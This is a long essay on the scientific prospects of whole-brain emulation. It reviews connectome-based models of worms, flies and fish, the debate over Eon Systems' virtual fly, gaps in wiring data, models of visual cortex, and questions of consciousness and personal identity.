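*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 paper, notes that the first map, from 1986, lacked many connections in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed, without good reason, that a few neurons were typical of the rest. The paper describes wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but possibly not sufficient.

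Even a complete wiring map, which shows where synapses are, doesn't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strong it is or how quickly it acts.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light would activate one chosen neuron, while a glowing protein showed which neurons responded. They held each worm still and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs passed their strict test for a reliable response.

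The team then built a computer model from the wiring diagram and stimulated the same neurons in it. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more than others, but the overall agreement was poor. The model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Choosing the best possible sign and strength for every known connection improved the fit, but it was still poor.

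One reason is that worm neurons also communicate outside their synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with a suitable receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms in which this kind of release is impaired. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. In normal worms, some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so an emulation can't treat all of them as a slowly changing background.

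Neuropeptides can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions were still poor for the mutants. The model also relied on common assumptions about how neurons respond, some of which may be wrong. Responses varied between trials, and sometimes a neuron was excited in one trial and inhibited in another. The worms were also less active than normal ones. The experiment is good evidence that this way of predicting activity from wiring doesn't work well, but a better model might make better predictions from the same map.

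Some worm models do reproduce particular behaviours. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, connects a brain model of multi-compartment neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a smaller model of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without any input, this model settles into a state that favours moving forward, as experiments suggest the real network does. Both models are useful for studying movement, but a worm also learns, lays eggs and responds to touch and temperature, and a model can find food without reproducing those behaviours.

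In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed a much larger programme of experiments to find out how each worm neuron's output depends on its inputs. They think existing optical methods could support hundreds of thousands of experiments in which researchers stimulate neurons and record the responses. Laboratories could combine their results because researchers can identify largely the same neurons in every worm. Machine learning would then turn the data into a model. If this works, it should show how much of the trouble with worm models comes from a lack of measurements.

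### What the fly's wiring predicts

The results from fruit flies are more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave 127,400 neurons the same simple rules:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is a neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from its synapses. Without new spikes, g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and v returns to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike raises g in each neuron it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. By these equations, a resting neuron needs simultaneous spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses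 to fire, or at fewer if the spikes keep coming.

The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter. The other electrical values come from earlier work on flies. Software predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and this determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

The team first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of the proboscis. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

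They also tested the model's predictions in living flies. They engineered flies in which light activated one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The table compares the results for 106 cell types with these predictions.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

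The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Most of these neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so even predicting "no movement" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 percent. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Leaving out the 106 cell types in the table lowers this to 84 percent.

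Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also made accurate predictions about grooming, which flies do when something disturbs their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from living flies matched the prediction. The synapse counts alone suggest that both groups should activate it, but in the model the second group also activates inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. This shows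 what a whole-brain map can add, because the direct connections alone don't reveal the inhibition.

The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom wouldn't lift the proboscis, perhaps because neurons in the model never fire without input. Inhibiting a neuron that is already quiet therefore does nothing, whereas in a real fly it may release another neuron that the first was holding back. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, probably because it leaves out neuropeptides. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those neurons had been silent.

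Wiring seems to predict much more in flies than in worms, but the tests were quite different. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two fly circuits, chosen because they were already well understood, and they don't expect their model to get absolute firing rates right. The fly model might do much worse on a test like the one for worms.

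The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* quotes a similar warning from Thomas Clandinin, a neurobiologist at Stanford. He compares connectome models to a pointillist painting, which shows a recognisable scene, though you can learn little from a single dot. In recordings from the fly's visual system, his colleague Timothy Currier found that neurons with similar connections didn't necessarily respond to similar things.

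### Eon's virtual fly

The fly model became famous in March 2026, when Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company in San Francisco, announced that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claims "91% behavior accuracy".

Eon Systems published a more careful account two days later. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as combining existing models. The brain model is the one from the 2024 paper, and Shiu now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons and uses it to direct the body, whose movements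 change what the fly senses next.

The brain model chooses among behaviours, and separate programs carry them out:

| Part of the demonstration | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | forward speed and steering, read from a few neurons | leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Grooming | a signal from neurons known to start it | leg movements, from a body controller |
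| Feeding | activity in MN9 and other proboscis motor neurons | the conversion of that activity into movement |
| Vision | very little influence on behaviour so far | activity calculated by a separate model of the visual system |

In a real fly, a nerve cord with about 15,000 neurons turns the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that none of these neurons are in the demonstration. The team also chose by hand how strongly each sensation activates the brain and how much each output neuron affects the body. The program reads only a few of the more than a thousand neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord.

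The accuracy figures don't measure the virtual fly's behavior. Andregg's 91 percent matches the share of 164 predictions that the brain model got right in 2024, before it had a body. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives a higher figure, reposting a passage from a newsletter by Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, which says that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The passage doesn't explain the number, but it is most likely the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the proboscis experiment. If so, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether activating a type of neuron lifts a fly's proboscis, not how accurately a virtual fly walks, grooms or searches for food.

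Many neuroscientists objected to the claim. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment. Her team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to train a network that connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. The fly walked, although its brain was modeled on that of an animal with no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. In the same article, Shiu says that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

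Brunton's experiment doesn't exactly match Eon's, because her team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says it chose the link by hand and used a body that could already walk. In the peer reviews published with *The digital sphinx*, reviewers also ask for better controls, such as replacing the worm's brain with a random network. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a rhythm that helps a fly walk. Even so, the experiment shows that realistic walking is very weak evidence for a realistic brain.

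Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a pre-programmed body can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning badly timed signals into normal steps. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants tests that compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly. This seems right, because a simulation can produce the correct behaviour even when its internal activity doesn't match the fly's. Shiu's shuffling test would also be useful. If the virtual fly behaved just as well with its connections shuffled, the fly's wiring would have contributed little to the result.

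Andregg has argued that uploading can have different levels. But if a partial upload only requires a model based on real wiring, the 2024 model already qualified. Adding a body doesn't make the brain model more accurate, and Eon itself says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Researchers are starting to fill in the missing parts. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's whole nervous system, which shows many local circuits working together to coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used wiring data to find a circuit that could generate the rhythm of a fly's steps. Brunton was one of the senior authors,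 so she is not against simulating connectomes. A virtual fly that used such circuits to move its own legs would be a much better test of the wiring.

### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can image almost the whole brain at once. They are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record whole-brain activity cell by cell. *ZAPBench* (2025) uses such a recording as a standard test for models. Researchers recorded a fish's brain activity for a couple of hours while showing it moving patterns and other visual stimuli. A model receives part of the recording and has to predict the activity of each of more than 70,000 neurons over roughly the next half minute.

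The first models did better than simple methods such as assuming that activity will stay the same, but they left a lot of room for improvement. They learned from activity alone, without wiring data, so a good score wouldn't make a model an emulation. It could learn which neurons tend to be active together without representing how one affects another.

Researchers are also mapping the synapses of the same fish, which will allow a more interesting test. Once the map is ready, they can compare a model that is given the wiring with an equally good model that isn't. If the wiring makes little difference, the map may lack something important, or nobody may have worked out how to use it, or the test may be too easy because neurons' recent activity is enough to predict the next few seconds.

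### Why recordings alone can't settle the settings

If wiring doesn't determine how a brain behaves, researchers could also record the brain's activity and adjust the model until its activity matches the recording. But many different models can match the same recording, which neuroscientists call degeneracy.

Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, with strengths a and b:

C = aA + bB

If A and B always fire together during the recording, C's response reveals only the sum a + b. Strengths of 2 and 2 fit as well as 3 and 1, or even 5 and −1, which would mean that B inhibits C. Recording for longer doesn't help unless A and B sometimes fire separately. Activating A alone solves the problem, because C's response then depends only on a.

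Real circuits have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a rhythm like the real circuit's, using very different combinations of synapse strengths and ion channels.

Degeneracy helps emulation in one way. If many settings work, the builders of a generic brain need to find only one of them, and real animals also differ from each other. But models that agree under one set of conditions may behave differently when the temperature changes or the animal learns something. Degeneracy is a much bigger problem for copying a particular person, because two settings that fit the same recording might store different memories.

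Wiring reduces the number of possible models by ruling out connections that don't exist. Stimulating neurons reduces it further, which is why Haspel's proposal relies on it, but this takes longer in larger brains. At one neuron every 30 seconds, as in the worm experiment, stimulating each of a fly's 140,000 neurons once would take 49 days, and doing the same for a human brain would take about 82,000 years. Researchers could stimulate many neurons at once, but they would also need to repeat the tests, since responses vary with what the rest of the brain is doing. Randi and colleagues tested some pairs of neurons as many as 59 times.

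Laboratories also couldn't spread this work across many people's brains, as they can across many worms, because nobody can match individual neurons between human brains. This is another reason a human emulation would have to get most of its settings from preserved tissue, so much depends on what the tissue's structure can reveal.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram omits, among other important things, the receptors on each cell, which determine whether a neurotransmitter excites or inhibits it. In the worm, the neuron SAADL releases acetylcholine, which excites many cells but inhibits the neuron OLLR, because OLLR has a receptor that responds to acetylcholine by letting in negatively charged chloride. Scientists had predicted this inhibition from the genes active in the two cells, and the experiment by Randi and colleagues confirmed it. Adding molecular labels to a wiring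 diagram can therefore make it much more useful.

Knowing that two neurons connect isn't enough to tell whether one excites or inhibits the other. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. Some neurons in mammals similarly release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters.

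Neuropeptides often act as neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. Hunger, for example, makes a fly's sugar-sensing pathway more responsive. Emulating a brain requires knowing which cells a neuromodulator affects and how its level changes over time. A scan might show the receptors, but it could show the level only at the moment of death.

Fly connectomes also leave out electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. Marder points out in The Transmitter that without them a model may miss many parallel routes through a circuit. Researchers at Janelia are developing markers to make these synapses visible.

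Glial cells are the brain's other main type of cell, and a human brain has roughly as many of them as neurons. They clear away used neurotransmitters and help control the chemicals around neurons. Brain models usually omit them. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia among the features whose importance for emulation is still poorly understood, so omitting them may be a reasonable simplification or a serious mistake.

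A good scan shows the shape of dendrites but usually not which ion channels they contain. Those channels affect how inputs on the same branch combine.

An emulation may not need everything on this list, since the fly model does fairly well without neuromodulators, electrical synapses, glia or dendrites. There is also good evidence that structure reveals more than sceptics might expect. In 2021, Holler and colleagues recorded the strength of connections between pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then measured the same synapses under an electron microscope. Synapse strength increased roughly linearly with size. If this holds generally, a scan could provide approximate strengths for trillions of synapses without testing each one.

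But the experiment covered only one kind of connection in one part of the mouse brain. A linear rule for that kind of connection might need different numbers for another kind. Size also doesn't fully determine how a synapse responds to a rapid series of spikes. Combining size with molecular labels would probably give better estimates than either alone.

### Models that can't learn

Even if a model started with every synapse at the right strength, it would soon need to change those strengths. Most whole-brain models can't do this. The synapses in Shiu's model have fixed strengths, and Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories. A human emulation with fixed synaptic strengths might remember its past, but it would forget a new conversation once the neural activity it caused had died away.

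The Transmitter quotes Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at Janelia, who says that changing with experience "makes a brain a brain" and finds it odd to design a model that ignores this. Such a model seems adequate for predicting how a fly reacts to sugar over the next second, but it is clearly inadequate for emulating a person.

Scientists know some of the rules for fast changes in connection strength. At many synapses, an input that arrives a few hundredths of a second before the receiving neuron fires strengthens the connection, and one that arrives just after weakens it. Such a rule is easy to add to a model. But the exact timing varies between types of synapse, and neuromodulators such as dopamine can change the result, so one rule for the whole brain won't be enough.

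Changes over hours and days are much harder to model. A strengthened synapse tends to return to its earlier state within hours unless the cell makes new proteins to stabilise it. Sleep also affects which memories last. Scientists know many of the molecules involved, but they have no rules for predicting which synapses a given experience will change, or by how much.

The data are also hard to collect. Scans that show every synapse require killing the animal, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers can follow synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but only a tiny fraction of them. Whole-brain recordings usually last minutes or hours, so they show the activity that causes learning much better than the slow changes that follow.

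Small mistakes in these rules could add up. If a rule made a synapse grow 1 percent too much every hour, it would be more than five times too strong after a week. Real neurons have ways of preventing this, for example by weakening all their inputs together when they become too active. An emulation with similar controls might correct many of its own errors, and practice might restore skills that the scan had captured badly, though it can't restore the memory of an event that happened only once. The same controls could also keep overall activity normal while individual memories gradually changed, and tests lasting only a few hours would be unlikely to detect this.

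## Whether perception must be understood first

Anyone who builds a brain model has to decide which details to leave out and then test whether it works. Supporters of emulation think people can do both without knowing how a brain perceives, remembers or decides. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects a human emulation within a few decades, though he accepts that nobody understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality or consciousness. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to build a model, compare it with recordings, and use the mismatches to decide what to measure next.

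Critics, including some of the neuroscientists Horgan interviewed, doubt that this is enough. No model will match a brain in every respect, so its builders need to know which differences would stop it from working. A model of the visual cortex, for example, might have neurons that fire at the right average rates and still be unable to see.

Vision is a good test of this disagreement because scientists have studied it more than almost any other ability and can show the same film to an animal and a model.

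### What is still unknown about seeing

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle. But their firing rates also rise with contrast, so one neuron's rate is ambiguous. Suppose neuron A responds best to vertical bars, neuron B responds best to tilted ones, and both rates are proportional to contrast. (The numbers are invented.)

| Picture | Neuron A, spikes per second | Neuron B, spikes per second |
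|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar, full contrast | 40 | 20 |
| Vertical bar, half contrast | 20 | 10 |
| Tilted bar, full contrast | 20 | 40 |

Neuron A fires at the same rate for the faint vertical bar and the tilted one. Contrast cancels out in the ratio of A's firing rate to B's, which is 2 for both vertical bars and one half for the tilted bar. The pattern across neurons therefore gives the angle, which neither neuron's rate gives alone.

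Real patterns involve far more neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, researchers can find the same collective patterns by recording completely different subsets of a population of neurons, and different individuals share these patterns. If so, an emulation might tolerate many errors in single neurons. But patterns that everyone shares can't distinguish one person's memories from another's.

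The timing of spikes may also carry information. In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues found that within about 150 milliseconds of seeing a photograph, people's brain signals differ depending on whether it contains an animal. Visual signals must pass through several stages in that time, so most neurons can fire only a few spikes each. The next stage could count spikes across many neurons at once, or it could respond to which neurons fire first. In 2008, Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister showed that in the salamander retina, the relative timing of the first spikes carries more information about a picture than the number of spikes. Nobody knows how much the human cortex relies on such timing.

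Another unsolved question is how the brain binds features into objects. Someone who sees a red square beside a green circle knows which colour belongs to which shape, although the neurons that respond to colour and shape are partly separate. The brain can't have a neuron for every combination, because 20 colours, 1,000 shapes, 1,000 positions, 20 sizes and 50 kinds of movement would make 20 billion combinations, more than the number of neurons in the cortex.

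One proposal is that neurons responding to the same object fire in step. Charles Gray and colleagues reported in 1989 that pairs of neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired in step when one long bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions. Researchers still dispute whether the brain uses this synchrony to bind features. Attention seems to matter too, since people who glimpse several coloured letters sometimes match a colour with the wrong letter.

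As Sandberg and Bostrom argue, an accurate enough model would synchronise without anyone planning it. But if synchrony binds features, small timing errors could make a model confuse objects even when its average firing rates looked normal.

Responses to the same picture also depend on what the animal is doing. Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found in 2010 that many neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond more than twice as strongly when the mouse runs. Expectation also affects responses. In 2016, Aris Fiser and colleagues had mice run repeatedly through the same virtual tunnel. Some visual neurons began firing shortly before a familiar picture appeared, and others fired strongly when the experimenters left the picture out.

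The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues more generally that the body shapes what the brain does, and that neuroscientists often neglect this when they study one part of the brain. A model of vision that receives only pictures would treat the effects of running and expectation as noise.

### Building a visual cortex from its parts

In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. About 52,000 of its neurons have branches and ion channels. Another 179,000 simpler neurons surround them, so that the detailed neurons near the edge still receive realistic input. The team modelled 17 classes of neuron, used published data to estimate how likely each class is to connect to the others, and generated wiring to match. They then adjusted the connection strengths until the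 model's activity resembled recordings from mice.

They also built a version with the same wiring but only point neurons, and it reproduced the distribution of firing rates about as well. That seems encouraging for emulation, because point neurons need far less computation.

The detailed model can also be tested against electrical currents in the cortex. When a neuron receives input, current flows into the cell in some places and out in others, and a probe through the cortex can record the resulting pattern layer by layer. In 2023, Atle Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model didn't reproduce the recorded pattern. They could correct the currents by moving synapses to different positions on the neurons' branches, which barely changed the firing rates. Changing the strengths of synapses altered the firing rates but had little effect on the currents. To reproduce the later part of the response,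 they also had to add feedback from higher visual areas.

A model can therefore have its synapses in the wrong places and still pass a test based on spikes. Misplaced synapses might not matter for what a mouse sees in the next second, but they could matter a great deal for learning, which depends partly on chemical changes at particular points on a neuron's branches. A good theory of what the branches do would help settle how much placement matters. Without one, cautious builders would have to match everything they can measure.

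Supporters of emulation can also cite the study, because Rimehaug's team found the model's faults by comparing it with recordings, without needing a theory of perception. But the need for feedback shows that modelling one area accurately may require modelling the areas connected to it.

### Predicting responses without copying the brain

Eric Wang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach, training an artificial neural network to predict the responses of a mouse's visual cortex without copying its wiring. Stanford's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) reports that they recorded over 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*, whose movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system, while cameras tracked the animals' eyes and behaviour. The network learned from all the mice together, and a little more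 training then adapted it to any one mouse.

These "digital twins" could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to still images and new films. They also gave information about the neurons' anatomy, although the team trained them only on activity. Andreas Tolias, the senior researcher, suggests trying many experiments on a twin and repeating the most promising ones in a real brain.

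This is a useful tool, but predicting the response to a new film is different from predicting the effects of changing the brain. The network contains no receptors, for example, so it can't directly represent a drug that blocks one. It might learn the drug's effects from recordings of drugged mice, but it couldn't predict them from the biology.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) combined a circuit's wiring with knowledge of what the circuit does. They used measured connections to build a network of 64 cell types from the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways. Most of the cells' electrical properties were unknown, so a learning program adjusted those properties until the network could detect motion in films. The team didn't train the network on recordings from flies, but its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

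This is good evidence that a connectome can reveal a lot about activity, but the method also required the researchers to know the circuit's function. Decades of research had established that these cells detect motion. Nobody could specify the function of most of the human brain that precisely. Knowing the function here made up for some of the missing measurements, which supports the critics' view that understanding helps.

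A model by Anand Pathak, Richard Granger and colleagues relies on such knowledge even more. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* reports that they built it from small circuits that perform basic computations and follow the electrical and chemical principles of real cells. It learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories with almost the same erratic progress as laboratory animals, without training on data from them. The model also helped the researchers notice odd activity in a group of neurons that they had overlooked in the animals. The match is impressive, but it covers one simple task, and several of the researchers have founded a company to develop uses for such models.

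### The microprocessor experiment

More data, even perfect data, might not produce understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this by applying popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understand completely. They studied the chip's 3,510 transistors while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

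The researchers disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some of them stopped one game but not the others. Those transistors do general jobs that only that game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call them, for example, "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The researchers also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen, as vision researchers do with neurons. Some transistors' activity was neatly related to brightness, but this revealed little about what they do. The methods found many patterns but didn't satisfactorily explain how the chip processes information.

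The experiment shows that a method can produce clear, repeatable results that are misleading about how a system works. It doesn't prove that the methods it tested fail on brains, because chips and brains are organised very differently and neuroscientists usually begin with hypotheses about what a circuit does.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also contains an argument for emulation. Jonas and Kording ran their experiments on a software copy of the chip, made possible by a project called Visual6502. Its members had removed the casing from a real chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope, traced the wiring and worked out how the transistors were connected. The copy ran the games, though the people who copied the chip didn't need to know how *Donkey Kong* works. The plan for emulating a brain is very close to this method.

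The Visual6502 team did know how a transistor works, though, and had the chip's complete wiring. Somebody copying a brain has no comparable rule for each kind of neuron. With only the wiring, the team would have had much the same problem as people who model the worm.

The Carboncopies foundation has set up a Brain Emulation Challenge to test reconstruction methods in a similar way. It generates artificial brains whose workings it knows exactly, then gives researchers data from which to reconstruct them. This can reveal that a method doesn't work, but it can't show that a successful method would work on a real brain, which may contain important features that the designers of the artificial ones didn't know to include.

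### What a forecast of emulation depends on

Predicting a brain's responses, reproducing the mechanism behind them and understanding that mechanism are different achievements, although they sometimes occur together. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for a spike both predict its shape and explain it by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium leaving more slowly. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* argues that AI is separating prediction from explanation. Its example is AlphaFold, which makes accurate predictions but provides no explanation that people can reason with.

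Researchers still disagree about whether predictive models of the brain will lead to explanations. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, ask whether large AI models will transform brain science. They think scientists first need to understand how the models work, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026). An essay about language models in The Transmitter makes a similar point about the "brain score", which measures how closely a model's activity matches a brain's. A high score rarely shows why the two are alike, so researchers need to find the mechanisms inside the model and see what happens when they change them.

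Emulating a brain requires reproducing its mechanism. Accurate predictions are needed to check the result, but Wang's network makes them without containing a copy of the mouse's brain. Emulation doesn't in principle require a full understanding of perception, as the copied chip illustrates, but Kurzweil's plan to build machines on the brain's principles does require understanding.

Builders also wouldn't need a theory of vision to check an emulation. They could test whether it recognises faces, sees the same optical illusions as people and responds normally when they stimulate part of its visual cortex. The field doesn't yet have standard tests of behaviour and of responses to such interventions, but Zanichelli and colleagues want them.

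Deciding what to do when the emulation fails a test is harder. If researchers suspect that it lacks some of 20 biological details, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of details they could include. Adding details one at a time might mislead them if two details work only together. A theory of which details affect the failed ability would greatly shorten the search. Trial and error might be enough for a fly, but every attempt would be expensive for a human emulation that needs tens of thousands of processors.

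Emulating a brain probably doesn't require understanding perception first, but how much people understand could still affect the date by decades. Forecasts like Schons's implicitly assume either that few important details are missing or that work on small animals will find most of them.

### Stanford's digital brain

Several teams are now building large predictive models of brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models, like language models, will keep improving as they are trained on more data. It names Meta, Stanford and Neuralink among those that have released or begun such models this year. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will help explain the brain, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

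Stanford announced its project on 2 November. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to combine two kinds of brain scan. Functional MRI with a very strong magnet measures changes in blood oxygen to within about a millimetre, but it is slow. A wearable helmet measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, with millisecond timing, but locates the activity less precisely. The project has ten planned campaigns, each adding another area of mental function. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their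 attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, first in one scanner and then in the other. The model will therefore have to combine recordings made at different times, between which people's attention and expectations may have changed.

The team first aims to predict how a brain will respond to new situations. Later, it hopes to help doctors understand brain disorders and choose treatments. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, Chan (2026) reports that Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, wants to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. Chan also reports that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

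The Transmitter reports questions about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. One reason for doubt is the Stanford team's "super-resolution" hypothesis that a model matching both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will capture activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps rivalling recordings from inside the brain.

This may work for patterns somewhat smaller than a millimetre, but it seems very unlikely to recover the activity of individual neurons. If two neurons in the same cubic millimetre swapped their activity, the scans would look almost the same. Lappalainen's model shows that training on a task can supply missing details, but it also had the fly's wiring, and the Stanford model won't have comparable data. The Stanford model's finer predictions could be checked against recordings from surgical patients. UCSF Magazine's *Building a silicon brain* describes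 recording hundreds of single neurons in a person's brain during surgery.

Results from simpler human models also suggest caution. *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, in The Brighter Side, describes a study that fitted models with only 90 brain regions each to MRI scans of 6,986 people. In a comparison covering 2,018 of the participants, personalised models matched brain activity 12 percent better on average than group models. The models' settings also correlated with grey matter volume, which the researchers hadn't used to fit them, but only at 0.27 on average. The models capture some real differences between individuals, but many different combinations of biological processes could produce the same scans.

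The name "digital twin" is debatable. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, quoted in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, says a digital twin represents a specific person and stays connected to that person's brain through data. Stanford plans to train its model on many people, so it would meet this definition only if the team adapted it to one person and kept updating it.

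By the definitions used here, Stanford's model would be a simulation. It is meant to match brain signals and behaviour, which an artificial network can do in a different way from a brain. It would also not qualify as a minimal brain emulation, because it would have neither a connectome nor a model neuron for nearly every real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say scans taken from outside the skull lack the detail that emulation needs.

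The model might still count as a very coarse emulation if its parts represented patches of brain and affected one another as the real patches do. To establish this, the team would have to stimulate part of someone's brain and check whether the model had predicted how the activity spreads, since matching scans wouldn't be enough. Yamins's interest in interventions may lead to such tests, but even a model that passed them wouldn't represent individual synapses.

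## Whether an emulation would be conscious, or the same person

An emulation could pass every test of behaviour and brain activity, and it could still be unclear whether it is conscious or whether it is the person whose brain was scanned. These questions affect forecasts because people who seem to disagree about a date may be predicting different events. Suppose an emulation of a woman is running in 2050 and talks just as she did. Anyone who predicted a working emulation by mid-century was right, but anyone who predicted that she would live on in a computer was right only if the emulation is conscious and is the same person.

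Zanichelli and colleagues don't address whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person as the original, so the progress they describe is towards a model that works like a brain. Philosophers usually call a creature conscious if it feels like something to be that creature. It probably feels like something to be a bat, but not to be a stone.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers makes a well-known argument that an emulation would be conscious. He holds that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A functional organisation consists of a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the others and on outside input. An accurate emulation would share the brain's functional organisation at whatever level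 of detail it copies.

Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of someone's brain could have the same organisation and feel nothing. He then imagines surgeons replacing the person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would never change, but if the assumption is right, their experience would have to disappear at some point.

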